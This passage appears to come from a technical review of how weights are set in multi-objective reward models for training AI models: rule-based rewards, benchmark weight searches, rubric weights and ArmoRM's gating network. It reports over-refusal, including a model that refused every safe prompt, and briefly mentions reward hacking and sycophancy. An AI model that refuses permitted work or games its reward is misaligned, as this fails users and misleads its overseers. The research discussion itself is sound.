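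Mu and colleagues break the guidelines down into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". A grader (a language model prompted with a description and a few examples) judges one proposition at a time. The researchers chose narrow propositions because language models judged these more accurately than whole responses against long guidelines. Each proposition's score is the probability the grader gives to "yes", so a doubtful yes counts for less than a clear one.

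Rules then sort responses into five classes: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. What counts as a fault depends on the response type. Advice to see a professional is compulsory in a soft refusal and a flaw in a hard one. To get the probability of a class, the method multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescales the five results so that they add up to 1. These class probabilities and the individual propositions are the features $\phi_i$ in a linear reward:

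$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. The helpfulness score $R_{\text{rm}}$ has a fixed weight of 1, so each $w_i$ is the number of helpfulness points its feature is worth.

### Fitting the weights to a ranking

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues needed responses whose correct ranking they already knew, so they had a model write them. For each request that called for a hard refusal, the model wrote one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, such as a lecture or a change of subject, and one response with the forbidden content. Automatic filters checked each response for the requested traits, and the model tried again if any were missing. Four responses for each of about 6,700 prompts produced many ranked pairs without any human ranking.

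The fit then minimizes a hinge loss. For every pair in which $y_a$ should outrank $y_b$, the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\bigr)$$

and the optimizer reduces the average over all pairs. A pair costs nothing once the better response leads by at least 1 point. Below that margin, the cost rises by the size of the shortfall. Mu and colleagues also add a penalty on large weights, as strong as they could make it without causing more ranking errors. With only about twenty weights to find, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and around 300 prompts per response type turned out to be enough.

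Suppose the reward model gives an ideal refusal 0.5, a judgmental refusal 0.7 and disallowed content 2.0. These are invented numbers, but the pattern is plausible for a model that has only learned to prefer helpful answers. The correct order is the reverse. Weights of −1.2 on "judgmental" and −3.5 on "disallowed" fix it:

| Response | Reward model | Rule term | Total | Reward model, doubled | Total with the same weights |
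|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** | 1.0 | **1.0** |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.7 | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Disallowed content | 2.0 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

In the original fit, each response scores exactly 1 point more than the next, so the loss is zero, and smaller penalties would not achieve that. If a new reward model ranks everything the same way but doubles the scores, the old weights put disallowed content (0.5) above the judgmental refusal (0.2). The smallest penalties that restore a zero loss are then −1.4 and −5.0.

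The weights are therefore specific to the reward model they were fitted with, and reusing them with another is risky. Wang and colleagues' best reward model for HelpSteer2-Preference gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a penalty of 3.5 points would make little difference across most of that range.

The example also shows that people supply only an order for a fit of this kind. They don't have to say how much worse disallowed content is than a lecture, whereas in swing weighting people judge the sizes of such differences. Supplying an order is much easier, but it means readers can't take the fitted weights as a statement of what OpenAI considers important. The penalty on disallowed content is nearly three times the penalty on lecturing mainly because the reward model scored disallowed content so highly.

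### Checking the reward before training

Before running any reinforcement learning, Mu and colleagues test the combined reward on ranked responses that they held back from the fit. Their error rate is the share of comparisons involving an ideal response in which the other response scores higher. They repeated the test with graders of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4:

| Grader | Accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusal | Ranking errors, soft refusal | Ranking errors, comply |
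|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, yet the reward built on it still ranked hard refusals correctly about 95% of the time. A fit can exploit a grader that is consistently wrong by giving its verdict the opposite sign. It had much less success with requests that the assistant should answer. Training showed the same pattern: as the grader got larger, safety stayed about the same while over-refusals fell. (The accuracy figures are slightly flattering, since the team tuned the grader's prompts on the same 518 hand-labelled responses.)

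The check ignores comparisons between two flawed responses. The doubled reward model in the example would therefore pass with no errors, because the ideal refusal still scores highest. This would matter early in training, when a policy may rarely produce an ideal refusal. If it samples one judgmental refusal and one disallowed response, their average reward is 0.35 and the disallowed response gets a positive advantage of 0.15, so training would make disallowed content more likely.

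The reward also depends on an automatic label for each prompt, since the label determines which features and ranking apply. When the label is wrong, even well-fitted weights reinforce the wrong behavior. Human labellers agreed with 85% of the "comply" labels, 90% of the "hard refusal" labels and 96% of the "soft refusal" labels.

### What the fitted weights achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large assistant. They trained the first on helpfulness alone. For the second, they added ratings from annotators who knew the guidelines well and scored responses to the safety prompts from 1 to 7. They trained the third with the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. They decided that 283 of the prompts should be answered and 70 should get a hard refusal. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the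 two columns before it. The last two columns give the share of safe responses to 790 prompts that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged as unsafe. These prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

| Training | Not unsafe, human evaluation | Not over-refusing, human evaluation | F1 | WildChat, OpenAI's grader | WildChat, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% | 85.7% |
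| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% | 95.2% |

In the human evaluation, the model trained with the rule-based reward scores 1.3 points higher on F1 than the helpful-only model, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so this evaluation alone is weak evidence that the rules helped. On WildChat, the helpful-only model gave unsafe responses to 31% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the rule-based model.

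Most of this discrepancy probably arises because the human evaluation reports "not unsafe" as a share of all responses, and four fifths of the prompts were safe to answer, which left few chances for an unsafe response. The percentages imply roughly twenty unsafe responses from the helpful-only model and ten from the rule-based one. If nearly all of these came from the 70 harmful requests, the rates on those requests would be around 30% and 14%, and the first is close to the WildChat result. The WildChat comparison is the better evidence that the rules made the model safer, although OpenAI's grader also supplied the reward in training. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that had no part in training, also showed a clear improvement, with the unsafe share falling from 14% to 5%.

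F1 itself weights two principles, and it gives a point of safety and a point of usefulness about the same weight when the two scores are about equal. A developer who thinks giving out bomb instructions once is worse than a hundred needless refusals would pick the model trained on human safety data, which was the safest on every test.

That model over-refuses partly because of an accident in its training data. The first version refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. The annotators had followed their instructions, but only a third of the safe prompts in their data included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though the safety ratings made up just 1% of its training data. To correct this, Mu and colleagues added bad refusals by hand.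 Another round of fixes might have narrowed the gap, so the comparison favors rules partly because a faulty rule is faster to find and fix.

The rules can also correct a reward model that is too cautious. In experiments with medium-sized policies, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points. Adding them to one trained on outdated safety data cut over-refusals by about 10 points and slightly improved safety.

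*Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. For OpenAI's later reasoning models, the *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about the safety guidelines before it answers a potentially unsafe prompt. A developer can still use a weighted reward to train a model that reasons this way.

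### Setting the weights by hand

Mu and colleagues also tried giving the five classes evenly spaced weights instead of fitting them: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable but flawed, −1/3 each for unacceptable and illogical, and −1 for disallowed. One run used these weights unchanged, and another multiplied them by 10. The results below are for medium-sized policies. The safety and over-refusal headings in the paper's results table seem to be swapped for these runs, so the figures here follow its written discussion.

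| Weights | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Hard refusals in ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, scale 1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set, scale 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |

Fitting the weights raised F1 by about one point, which is no larger than the measurement uncertainty. The three settings mostly make different trade-offs between safety and over-refusal. With hand-set weights at scale 10, the policy was nearly as safe as the one trained on human data and refused far less. But at scale 1, the policy almost never refused in the form that the guidelines required, although it did avoid disallowed content.

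The worked example suggests why. With hand-set weights at scale 1, the ideal refusal scores 1.5, disallowed content 1.0 and the judgmental refusal 0.37. The ideal response comes first, but the reward model's scores still determine much of the rest. At scale 10 the totals are 10.5, −2.6 and −8.0, and the reward model's scores hardly affect them. Even with evenly spaced weights, which may look neutral, the developer must still choose the scale, and that choice had a large effect here.

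It is less clear why heavier weights led to more over-refusal, since the rules also penalize needless refusals. Wrong labels could explain part of it. If about one in ten prompts labelled for hard refusal should get a different response, a tenfold reward for refusing trains the model more strongly to refuse those prompts too.

### Searching for weights on a benchmark

Wang and colleagues had a different problem with HelpSteer2. Their reward models produce five ratings for each response, but RewardBench needs a single score to compare. They searched for the weights that picked the better response most often. For training policies, they used a shorter sum that leaves out two of the attributes:

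| Attribute | Found for the 70B reward model | Found for the 340B reward model | Used to train policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0 |

Verbosity gets a negative weight even though it has a slightly positive correlation with helpfulness in the human ratings (0.06). This is possible because the weight reflects what verbosity adds once the other four ratings are known, which the correlation doesn't take into account. If two responses are equally helpful, correct, coherent and complex, the wordier one is more likely to be labeled worse in RewardBench.

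A negative weight can change which response ranks higher. Suppose a longer answer gains half a point of helpfulness and a full point of verbosity, with the other ratings unchanged. Under the benchmark weights found for the 70B model, its score changes by 0.325 − 0.4 = −0.075, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The same team's training score, which uses the same reward model, instead favors the longer answer by 0.325.

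Leaving out verbosity did no visible harm in that project. The average answer went from 1,514 characters to 1,497 after a short run of PPO (64 steps). In the follow-up project, Wang and colleagues trained policies on a single score learned from comparisons, with no separate verbosity rating to subtract. Answers grew from 1,729 characters to 1,843 with PPO and to 2,200 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that raised the reward further. This gives developers who want to penalize length a reason to score verbosity separately, though the two projects differ in too many ways to show that the scoring caused the difference.

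Individual weights from a search are not very informative. The weight on helpfulness is more than twice as large for the 70B model as for the 340B model, even though both were trained on the same ratings. Because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, a search can move weight from one to the other with little effect on which response scores higher. The difference in weights is therefore not good evidence that helpfulness matters less for the larger model.

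#### The benchmark's own preferences

Wang and colleagues chose the weights on RewardBench and then reported RewardBench scores of 88.8 and 92.0. Tuning on the test set ordinarily inflates the result, but the inflation is probably small here because five weights are too few to overfit 2,985 pairs. The more serious risk is that the chosen weights favor whatever traits happen to be common in RewardBench's preferred responses.

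RewardBench's overall score is the plain average of four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), so safety counts for a quarter, and the reasoning category gives extra weight to mathematics. A developer who tunes weights to maximise the overall score adopts those proportions without choosing them. Some of the benchmark's correct answers also come from a model rather than from people. In the hard chat category, Wang and colleagues found that their best reward model and a leading competitor were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets labelled by humans, but the competitor was ahead by 11 to 19 points on those labelled by GPT-4. They suspect that the competitor's training data included GPT-4's judgements. Weights tuned on the same pairs could pick up GPT-4's preferences in the same way.

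The weights that rank pairs best also do not necessarily train the best policy. Correctness has the largest weight in Wang and colleagues' training score, but after PPO their policy fell from 0.603 to 0.563 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model accepts common falsehoods. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the form the test takes. The weights are probably not the main cause, since a policy trained on the best and worst of ten responses, chosen by the same training score, reached 0.633.

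Some researchers don't search for weights. Wang and colleagues dropped four of the five attributes in one of their later reward models and kept only helpfulness, partly because a single score can't conflict with itself and needs no weights. Zhang and colleagues take a plain average of the attribute scores. This gives verbosity a positive weight, so a longer answer scores higher than an equally good short one. Wang and colleagues had much the same ratings but ended up penalizing length.

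### Weights on rubric criteria

With rubrics, someone has to choose weights for every prompt, so a search or a fit over the whole dataset doesn't apply directly. An expert or a language model usually assigns the weights while writing the criteria, as a language model does in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

This is hand-setting on a huge scale. One problem is that each criterion's influence depends on how many others the writer happened to list, because the reward is a share of the maximum possible points. Under the rubric for the locked-out user, a response earns 5 points for naming a lawful way back in, 3 for explaining proof of residence and 4 for leaving out step-by-step picking instructions. The maximum is 12, so leaving out the instructions is worth a third of the reward. If a more thorough writer adds 3 points for stating what a locksmith costs and 3 for suggesting a call to the landlord, the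 maximum rises to 18 and leaving out the instructions is worth only 22%.

Suppose one response meets the two original positive criteria without giving lock-picking instructions, and another meets all four positive criteria but includes the instructions. Under the short rubric, the first earns 12 out of 12 and the second 8 out of 12. Under the longer one, the first earns 12 out of 18 and the second 14 out of 18. The response with the instructions now wins, although the weight on them is unchanged. Adding positive criteria will have this effect unnoticed when a writer likes to itemize helpful details, or when a language model generates thousands of rubrics.

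Developers could catch such cases with the ranking check that Mu and colleagues use. They would write a few responses whose order no one would dispute, score them with the rubric, and revise the weights if the order comes out wrong. Some methods use comparisons to write the rubric itself. They show a language model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and ask for criteria that tell them apart, which keeps out criteria that every response would meet.

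In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add new criteria during training, drawing them from pairwise comparisons of responses. They argue that a rubric written in advance invites reward hacking and can't cover qualities that become important only as the policy's responses change. But if the reward is the score divided by the maximum possible score, each new criterion reduces the share of all the old ones, so a developer who wants the safety criteria to keep their influence has to raise their weights each time.

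### Who sets the weights

Someone has to supply the ranking for a fit, pick the benchmark for a search, or write the rubric. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on the guidelines, and do not address how to do so. In practice, a few employees usually decide, but a developer could consult the people the assistant affects, either by asking them how much each principle matters or by having them compare responses and inferring the weights from their choices.

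Averaging people's stated weights and training on their comparisons can favor different responses, even when everyone is honest. In the lock example, suppose 60 people out of 100 put a weight of 0.3 on harm avoidance and 40 put a weight of 0.8. The 60 rank the full instructions (A) first, the locksmith reply (B) second and the refusal (C) last. The 40 rank them in the opposite order. The average stated weight is 0.5, which gives the locksmith reply the highest score. But if the same people compare the responses in pairs, 60% prefer A to both B and C, and 60% prefer B to C. A reward model trained on those comparisons gives the full instructions the highest score.

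The comparisons don't record how strong people's preferences are. By their own weights, the 60 prefer A to B by only 0.06 points, while the 40 prefer B to A by 0.34, but each person counts as one vote. Stated weights keep this information but are easy to manipulate. If the 60 claimed not to care about harm at all, the average weight would drop to 0.32, and the full instructions would win. People are also bad at stating such numbers, like the user who considered helpfulness "three times as important".

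People can compare concrete responses without knowing anything about score ranges, but weights inferred from those comparisons also reflect accidents in the data. Annotators who liked US hotline numbers would have passed that preference on to the reward model, and a shortage of badly rated refusals produced an assistant that refused everything. No one had endorsed either outcome, so fitting weights to a ranking that people have written down and can defend seems safer than inferring them from thousands of separate choices, at least where the desired behavior is definite enough to rank. Mu and colleagues doubt that rules would work as well for something like essay quality.

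Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, avoid numerical weights. They separate learning what people value from reconciling their answers, which averaging does in one crude step. Participants vote on which of two values is wiser, and the votes form a network called a moral graph. Most people would find this question more natural than a request for a percentage. But the votes don't determine how much of the less wise value to give up for the wiser one, so a developer who wants to train on a weighted sum still has to decide that.

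More recent work tries to make inferred preferences readable. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to distil a reward model trained on human judgements into a rubric. They do this partly because such models pick up unintended biases, including sycophancy, from large, noisy datasets. A bias is hard even to find when it is spread across billions of parameters, but a developer can remove a bad criterion from a rubric. The rubric is informative only to the extent that it matches the reward model, and a bias that the distillation misses would stay in the original model.

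In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing stated values against choices. They collected the values behind a crowd's preferences on contested prompts, turned them into explicit rubrics, and found that the rubric scores predicted human rankings that hadn't been used to make the rubrics. So people's stated reasons bear some relation to what they choose, which is encouraging for anyone who would rather ask people what they value than infer it from their choices. But a rubric can predict the crowd's ranking well and still misrepresent a minority, and in the lock example, a rubric that accurately predicted the majority's choice would favor giving out the lock-picking instructions.

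## Letting the weights depend on the request

Fitting the weights or searching for them with a benchmark produces one set, which the developer applies to every request, from a soup recipe to a message from someone whose father has just collapsed. Rule-based rewards partly avoid this by using different features for each response type, and rubrics have separate weights for every prompt. Other researchers train a network that reads the request and sets the weights. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on how badly a single set of weights can fail.

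### When a fixed weighted sum is right

Decision analysts call the relevant condition mutual preferential independence. It holds when the way someone trades off any group of attributes doesn't depend on the levels of the others. A tenant comparing flats by rent, size and commute meets it only if they would pay the same extra rent for a second bedroom whether the commute is ten minutes or an hour. Keeney and Raiffa's textbook shows that, with at least three attributes and some technical assumptions, a sum with one term per attribute can represent someone's preferences if and only if the condition holds. The terms in that sum can be curved, as they are after the log-sigmoid transformation. A weighted sum of raw scores also needs a constant exchange rate, so that a point of brevity is worth the same amount of detail in a short reply as in a long one.

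Suppose a user writes that their father has collapsed and isn't breathing normally. Three yes-or-no scores record whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance, whether it is brief, and whether it explains what may be happening.

| Reply | Instruction | Brevity | Explanation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, says to call an ambulance | 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_I + w_B$ |
| Long, says to call an ambulance | 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_I + w_E$ |
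| Short, no instruction | 0 | 1 | 0 | $w_B$ |
| Long, no instruction | 0 | 0 | 1 | $w_E$ |

If both replies contain the instruction, the short one is better because the user must act quickly, so $w_B$ must be larger than $w_E$. If neither does, the long one is better because its description of cardiac arrest might prompt the user to phone for help, while a brief "stay calm" is useless. That requires $w_E$ to be larger than $w_B$, so no weights rank all four replies correctly.

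Making the weights depend on the request doesn't help here, because all four replies answer the same request and get the same weights. The reward would need a term that credits brevity only when the instruction is present. Request-dependent weights help when the trade-off changes from one request to another. A student who asks how the heart works should get an explanation even if it takes longer to read. A network that takes the request as input could raise $w_E$ for the student and $w_B$ for the emergency.

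Looking at attributes one at a time can easily miss such effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between people's choices and either the sentiment of a response (0.017) or its politeness markers (−0.007). The paper suggests that these features can still help a model that learns how they combine in context. A correlation near zero only rules out a consistent linear effect, so politeness could still help in one kind of conversation and hurt in another.

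### Different trade-offs and different score distributions

Weights that work in one context can fail in another because people want a different trade-off there. Suppose a trainee locksmith asks how to pick the lock, and the developer wants full instructions (A) for the trainee but the locksmith reply (B) for the locked-out user. If each response gets the same scores in both cases, A gets the higher reward only when the weight on harm avoidance is below 0.375, and B only when it is above, so no single weight can produce both results.

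In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found large differences of this kind between Reddit communities. They scored comments on 19 attributes, including humor, directness and values such as tradition. To train the scorers, they had a large model rewrite the same comment with more or less of one attribute. A second model then learned how much attention to give each attribute when predicting which of two comments got more net votes. Verbosity mattered most in scholarly communities, sarcasm and directness in those built around conflict, and empathy in support groups. These attention weights don't multiply scores directly, and the communities differ in their members as well as their topics. The results therefore show that trade-offs vary, but not how much of the variation comes from the request.

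Even when everyone wants the same trade-off, the same weights can also produce different results if the scores are distributed differently. Suppose a harm scorer trained mostly on English gives Swahili responses scores between 0.8 and 1, following the formula $s' = 0.8 + 0.2s$ from the earlier example. At equal weights, the reward favors the locksmith's number in English and the lock-picking instructions in Swahili. The natural fix is to rescale the scores in each language.

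*GDPO* (2026) reports that when objectives differ in difficulty, a policy often concentrates on the easiest one regardless of the weights. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates that, in a simplified model of training with a main and an auxiliary reward, the largest safe auxiliary weight varies between prompts. A single weight for all prompts would have to stay within the lowest of these limits, and for some prompts the limit is zero.

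To tell the two problems apart, a developer can ask people to rank comparable responses in both contexts. If the rankings agree across contexts but the rewards don't, the problem is in the scores. A network trained to match human choices can correct either problem, but its weights don't show which one it corrected. In the Swahili case, it would learn a weight of about 0.83 on harm avoidance, which would look like extra caution but would only compensate for the narrow scale of the harm scores. The trainee's case is also ambiguous, because a harm scorer that considered who was asking could rate the instructions as safer for a trainee, so the weights could stay the same.

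### How ArmoRM sets its weights

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights for each request. This group is separate from the HelpSteer and log-sigmoid teams. ArmoRM is still in use, and in July 2026 it was one of the two most downloaded of the dedicated reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested.

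ArmoRM first predicts 19 attribute scores. Wang and colleagues started with a Llama-3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, which most of them had helped train on comparisons in an earlier project. They froze it and fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs to ratings from eight public datasets. The outputs are the five HelpSteer attributes, five attributes from the UltraFeedback dataset, five for code, three scores for general quality, and one for safety. The team rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. They kept similar attributes separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and in UltraFeedback, because people had produced the HelpSteer ratings and GPT-4 had produced the UltraFeedback ones.

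The next step corrects for length. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and ArmoRM's weights can't be negative, so the weights alone could not penalize a response for being long. Each score $r_i$ therefore becomes

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

with $\lambda_i$ chosen so that the adjusted score has no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback data. If a longer answer gains 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.4 on verbosity, and $\lambda_i$ is 0.6, its adjusted helpfulness falls by 0.04. The $\lambda_i$ are the same for every request, so this part of ArmoRM is still a fixed trade-off. A user who wants a long, thorough report gets the same length penalty on each score as someone who wants a one-line answer.

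A small neural network called the gate then chooses the weights. Its input is the frozen model's internal representation of the prompt, which includes any earlier turns of the conversation but not the response that ArmoRM is scoring. Its 19 outputs are non-negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight on attribute $i$ for prompt $x$. Wang and colleagues want safety to get a large weight on prompts that could easily lead to unsafe responses and a small one on math problems.

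The team trained the gate without labels for the correct weights. They used roughly a million comparisons from ten datasets and adjusted the gate until the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones. The predicted chance that people prefer the chosen response is $\sigma(\beta(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}}))$, where $\beta$ is a learned scale that starts at 100. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) $\beta$ needs to be large because averages of scores between 0 and 1 differ little. A lead of 0.02 gives a chance of 88% when $\beta$ is 100, but only 50.5% when it is 1. The 19 scores stay frozen throughout, so the gate can change how much correctness counts but not what the correctness score measures.

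### What the benchmark scores show about the gate

In 2024, ArmoRM nearly matched NVIDIA's reward model with 340 billion parameters on RewardBench (89.0 against 89.3). Wang and colleagues compare it with the model that supplied its backbone:

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM with gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
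| Comparison model used as backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |

The ArmoRM team takes the 5.4-point gain as evidence that both the attribute scores and the gate are effective. But ArmoRM also has the verbosity correction and much more training data, and the team reports no version with the same 19 scores and fixed weights. The gate could therefore account for most of the gain or almost none of it. Testing a fixed-weight version would take little compute, since the team trained the gate on a single GPU from saved features and could have fitted 19 constant weights to the same comparisons.

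Newer reward models have since overtaken ArmoRM. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists it as 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard as of September 2025, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that models score much lower on its harder test than on the original. On 1,183 safety comparisons, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that ArmoRM was 84.8% accurate, while Skywork-8B, a newer model of similar size that gives a single score, was 92.2% accurate. ArmoRM was right on 90.5% of the comparisons about hazardous information but only 76.4% of those about discrimination. Only one of ArmoRM's 19 scores is for safety, so its gate can raise the weight on safety in general but can't distinguish between kinds of harm, except through scores designed for other purposes.

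### Selecting rules for each comparison

A different approach is to choose a few relevant rules from a long list. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. A language model rated pairs of responses from 0 to 1 on every rule. For each pair, the researchers then picked the five rules with the highest values of

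$$|\psi_i(x,y_A) - \psi_i(x,y_B)| + \gamma\,\text{sim}(x,u_i)$$

where $\psi_i$ is the rating on rule $u_i$, sim measures how close the rule is to the topic of the prompt, and $\gamma$ sets how much that closeness counts. The selected rules get equal weight and the other 95 get none. A rule that both responses follow equally well can't help to choose between them, and a rule about sexual harassment is irrelevant to putting out a fire.

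Rating every pair on 100 rules takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the five rules directly. They used it to label 1,000 new pairs, then trained the same Skywork-8B reward model on those labels. The result, RAMO, scored 95.1 on the safety part of RewardBench. The table compares RAMO with models trained on the same kind of data labelled in other ways.

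| Labels used for further training | Safety overall | Questions to refuse ("Do Not Answer") | Harmless questions to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Skywork-8B) | 92.7 | 77.2 | 96.4 |
| Five fixed rules | 92.9 | 77.2 | 96.0 |
| Five random rules per pair | 93.3 | 79.9 | 95.4 |
| Five rules chosen by GPT-4 | 92.8 | 75.7 | 96.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| Five rules with the largest gaps (RAMO) | **95.1** | **91.2** | 93.2 |

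This is a better test of adaptive weighting than ArmoRM's, because it includes fixed rules. But the gain is narrow, and some of it is a shift toward refusal rather than better judgement. Judging from the percentages, RAMO got 18 more of the 740 items right than Skywork-8B, including 19 more on the 136 "Do Not Answer" questions and 8 fewer on the 250 harmless ones. Against labels based on all 100 rules, RAMO's advantage is only 9 items, and it again makes more errors on harmless questions.

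The same pattern appears when Li and colleagues relabel the human comparisons of Bai and colleagues. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model trained on the new labels scores higher on safety than the one trained on the original human labels (93.7 against 91.2), but lower on harmless questions (89.6 against 94.0). Training with RAMO raised the average score on a safety test by 2.6 points for a policy with 1 billion parameters and by 0.7 for one with 3 billion. These gains are relative to the same policies before the training, so another reward model might have done as well.

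Li and colleagues also prove a theorem that the rules with the largest gaps carry the most information about which response is truly better. This can hold only if the judge's verdict on a rule is more reliable when the gap is larger. But the gap is also large when the judge badly misapplies a rule, and the method will then select that rule.

Choosing weights from the responses can also produce cyclic preferences, which a prompt-only gate avoids. For example, three responses to one prompt might score (1, 0.5, 0), (0, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 1) on three rules. If each comparison uses only the rule with the largest gap, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. No reward model can reproduce that cycle with a single score per response. Averaging five rules probably makes cycles rarer, but the labels can still conflict.

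### Do weights carry over to new contexts?

The direct way to test whether weights transfer is to fit them in one domain, language or group of people and apply them in another, keeping the same scorers. Few published studies seem to have done this, and most of the available evidence is about whole reward models or trained policies.

*Cheems* (2025) presents a benchmark for Chinese reward models that includes ArmoRM and FsfairX, which appears to have supplied ArmoRM's backbone. ArmoRM leads FsfairX by six points on the mostly English RewardBench (90.4 against 84.4), but by only half a point on the Chinese benchmark's first accuracy measure (71.5 against 71.0). Nearly all the benefit of the attribute scores, the verbosity correction and the gate disappears on the Chinese measure. The gate may not be the cause, though, because Skywork-8B has no gate and its lead over FsfairX also shrinks, from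 8.7 points to 1.1.

The results of Ghazaryan and Dönmez point the same way for domains. Among the five models they study closely, the order on safety, on everyday moral norms and on ethical reasoning is different each time, and none of these orders matches the one on RewardBench. A developer who tunes weights on one benchmark therefore has little assurance about the next. (Their ethics results depend heavily on how they word the prompt, so the order there is the least reliable.)

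*Dataset Featurization* (2025) comes closer to measuring the weights. It fits a linear preference model to each of two datasets. In the data of Bai and colleagues, the largest positive weights are on educational content (0.283) and clear sections (0.206). In SHP, a collection of Reddit comparisons, the largest are on conveying surprise (0.217) and being longer and more detailed (0.170). But the method appears to have produced a separate list of features for each dataset, so the two sets of weights aren't fully comparable, and nobody applied one set to the other dataset.

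Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train policies on one mixture of preferences and test them on others. In one setting, the objectives are ArmoRM's attribute scores. Their method trains policies for the worst mixture within a set distance of the training data, and they report that it beats ordinary training on unseen mixtures. That suggests ordinary training loses some performance when the mixture changes. The evidence on stability over time looks more encouraging. Li, Sclar and colleagues report that PrefPalette still performed well on Reddit data from a different period.

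Before they build a gate, developers can check their own data for trade-offs that depend on context. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups comparisons by topic and measures whether people's choices favor or penalize a trait within each group. It then repeats the measurement on two halves of the data and keeps only the effects that have the same sign in both. If a preference for bullet points appears in every topic, including condolence letters, the developer has probably found an unwanted bias rather than a trade-off that depends on context.

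### The risks of a learned gate

The weights a gate learns depend on which comparisons the developers happened to collect, not on anyone's choice of weights. About a third of the comparisons for ArmoRM's gate came from UltraFeedback, whose ratings GPT-4 produced. A developer can print the weights for any one prompt, but a safety team has no short list to debate and approve. Several of the 19 scores also overlap, which makes any single weight as hard to interpret as one from a benchmark search.

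Gating also makes a reward model's internals harder to study. An ordinary reward model computes its score by projecting its final internal state onto one fixed direction, so researchers can measure how much each component adds along that direction. ArmoRM has 19 directions and combines them differently for each prompt. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, uses the average of the 19 instead. No concept such as agreement or formality had a cosine similarity above 0.08 with this average, compared with a maximum of 0.34 with Skywork-8B's reward direction. The components that mattered most also varied more between types of comparison in ArmoRM.

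These results are hard to interpret because ArmoRM never scores anything with the plain average. A concept could be important under the weights for medical prompts but disappear when Nadaf averages all 19 directions. His main finding, that a component's measured contribution doesn't predict what happens when he alters it, applies to both models. The average rank correlation was −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for Skywork-8B, based on three response pairs each, so the mismatch isn't specific to gating. For a single prompt, an auditor can read off the gate's weights and combine the directions exactly, but the result applies only to that prompt.

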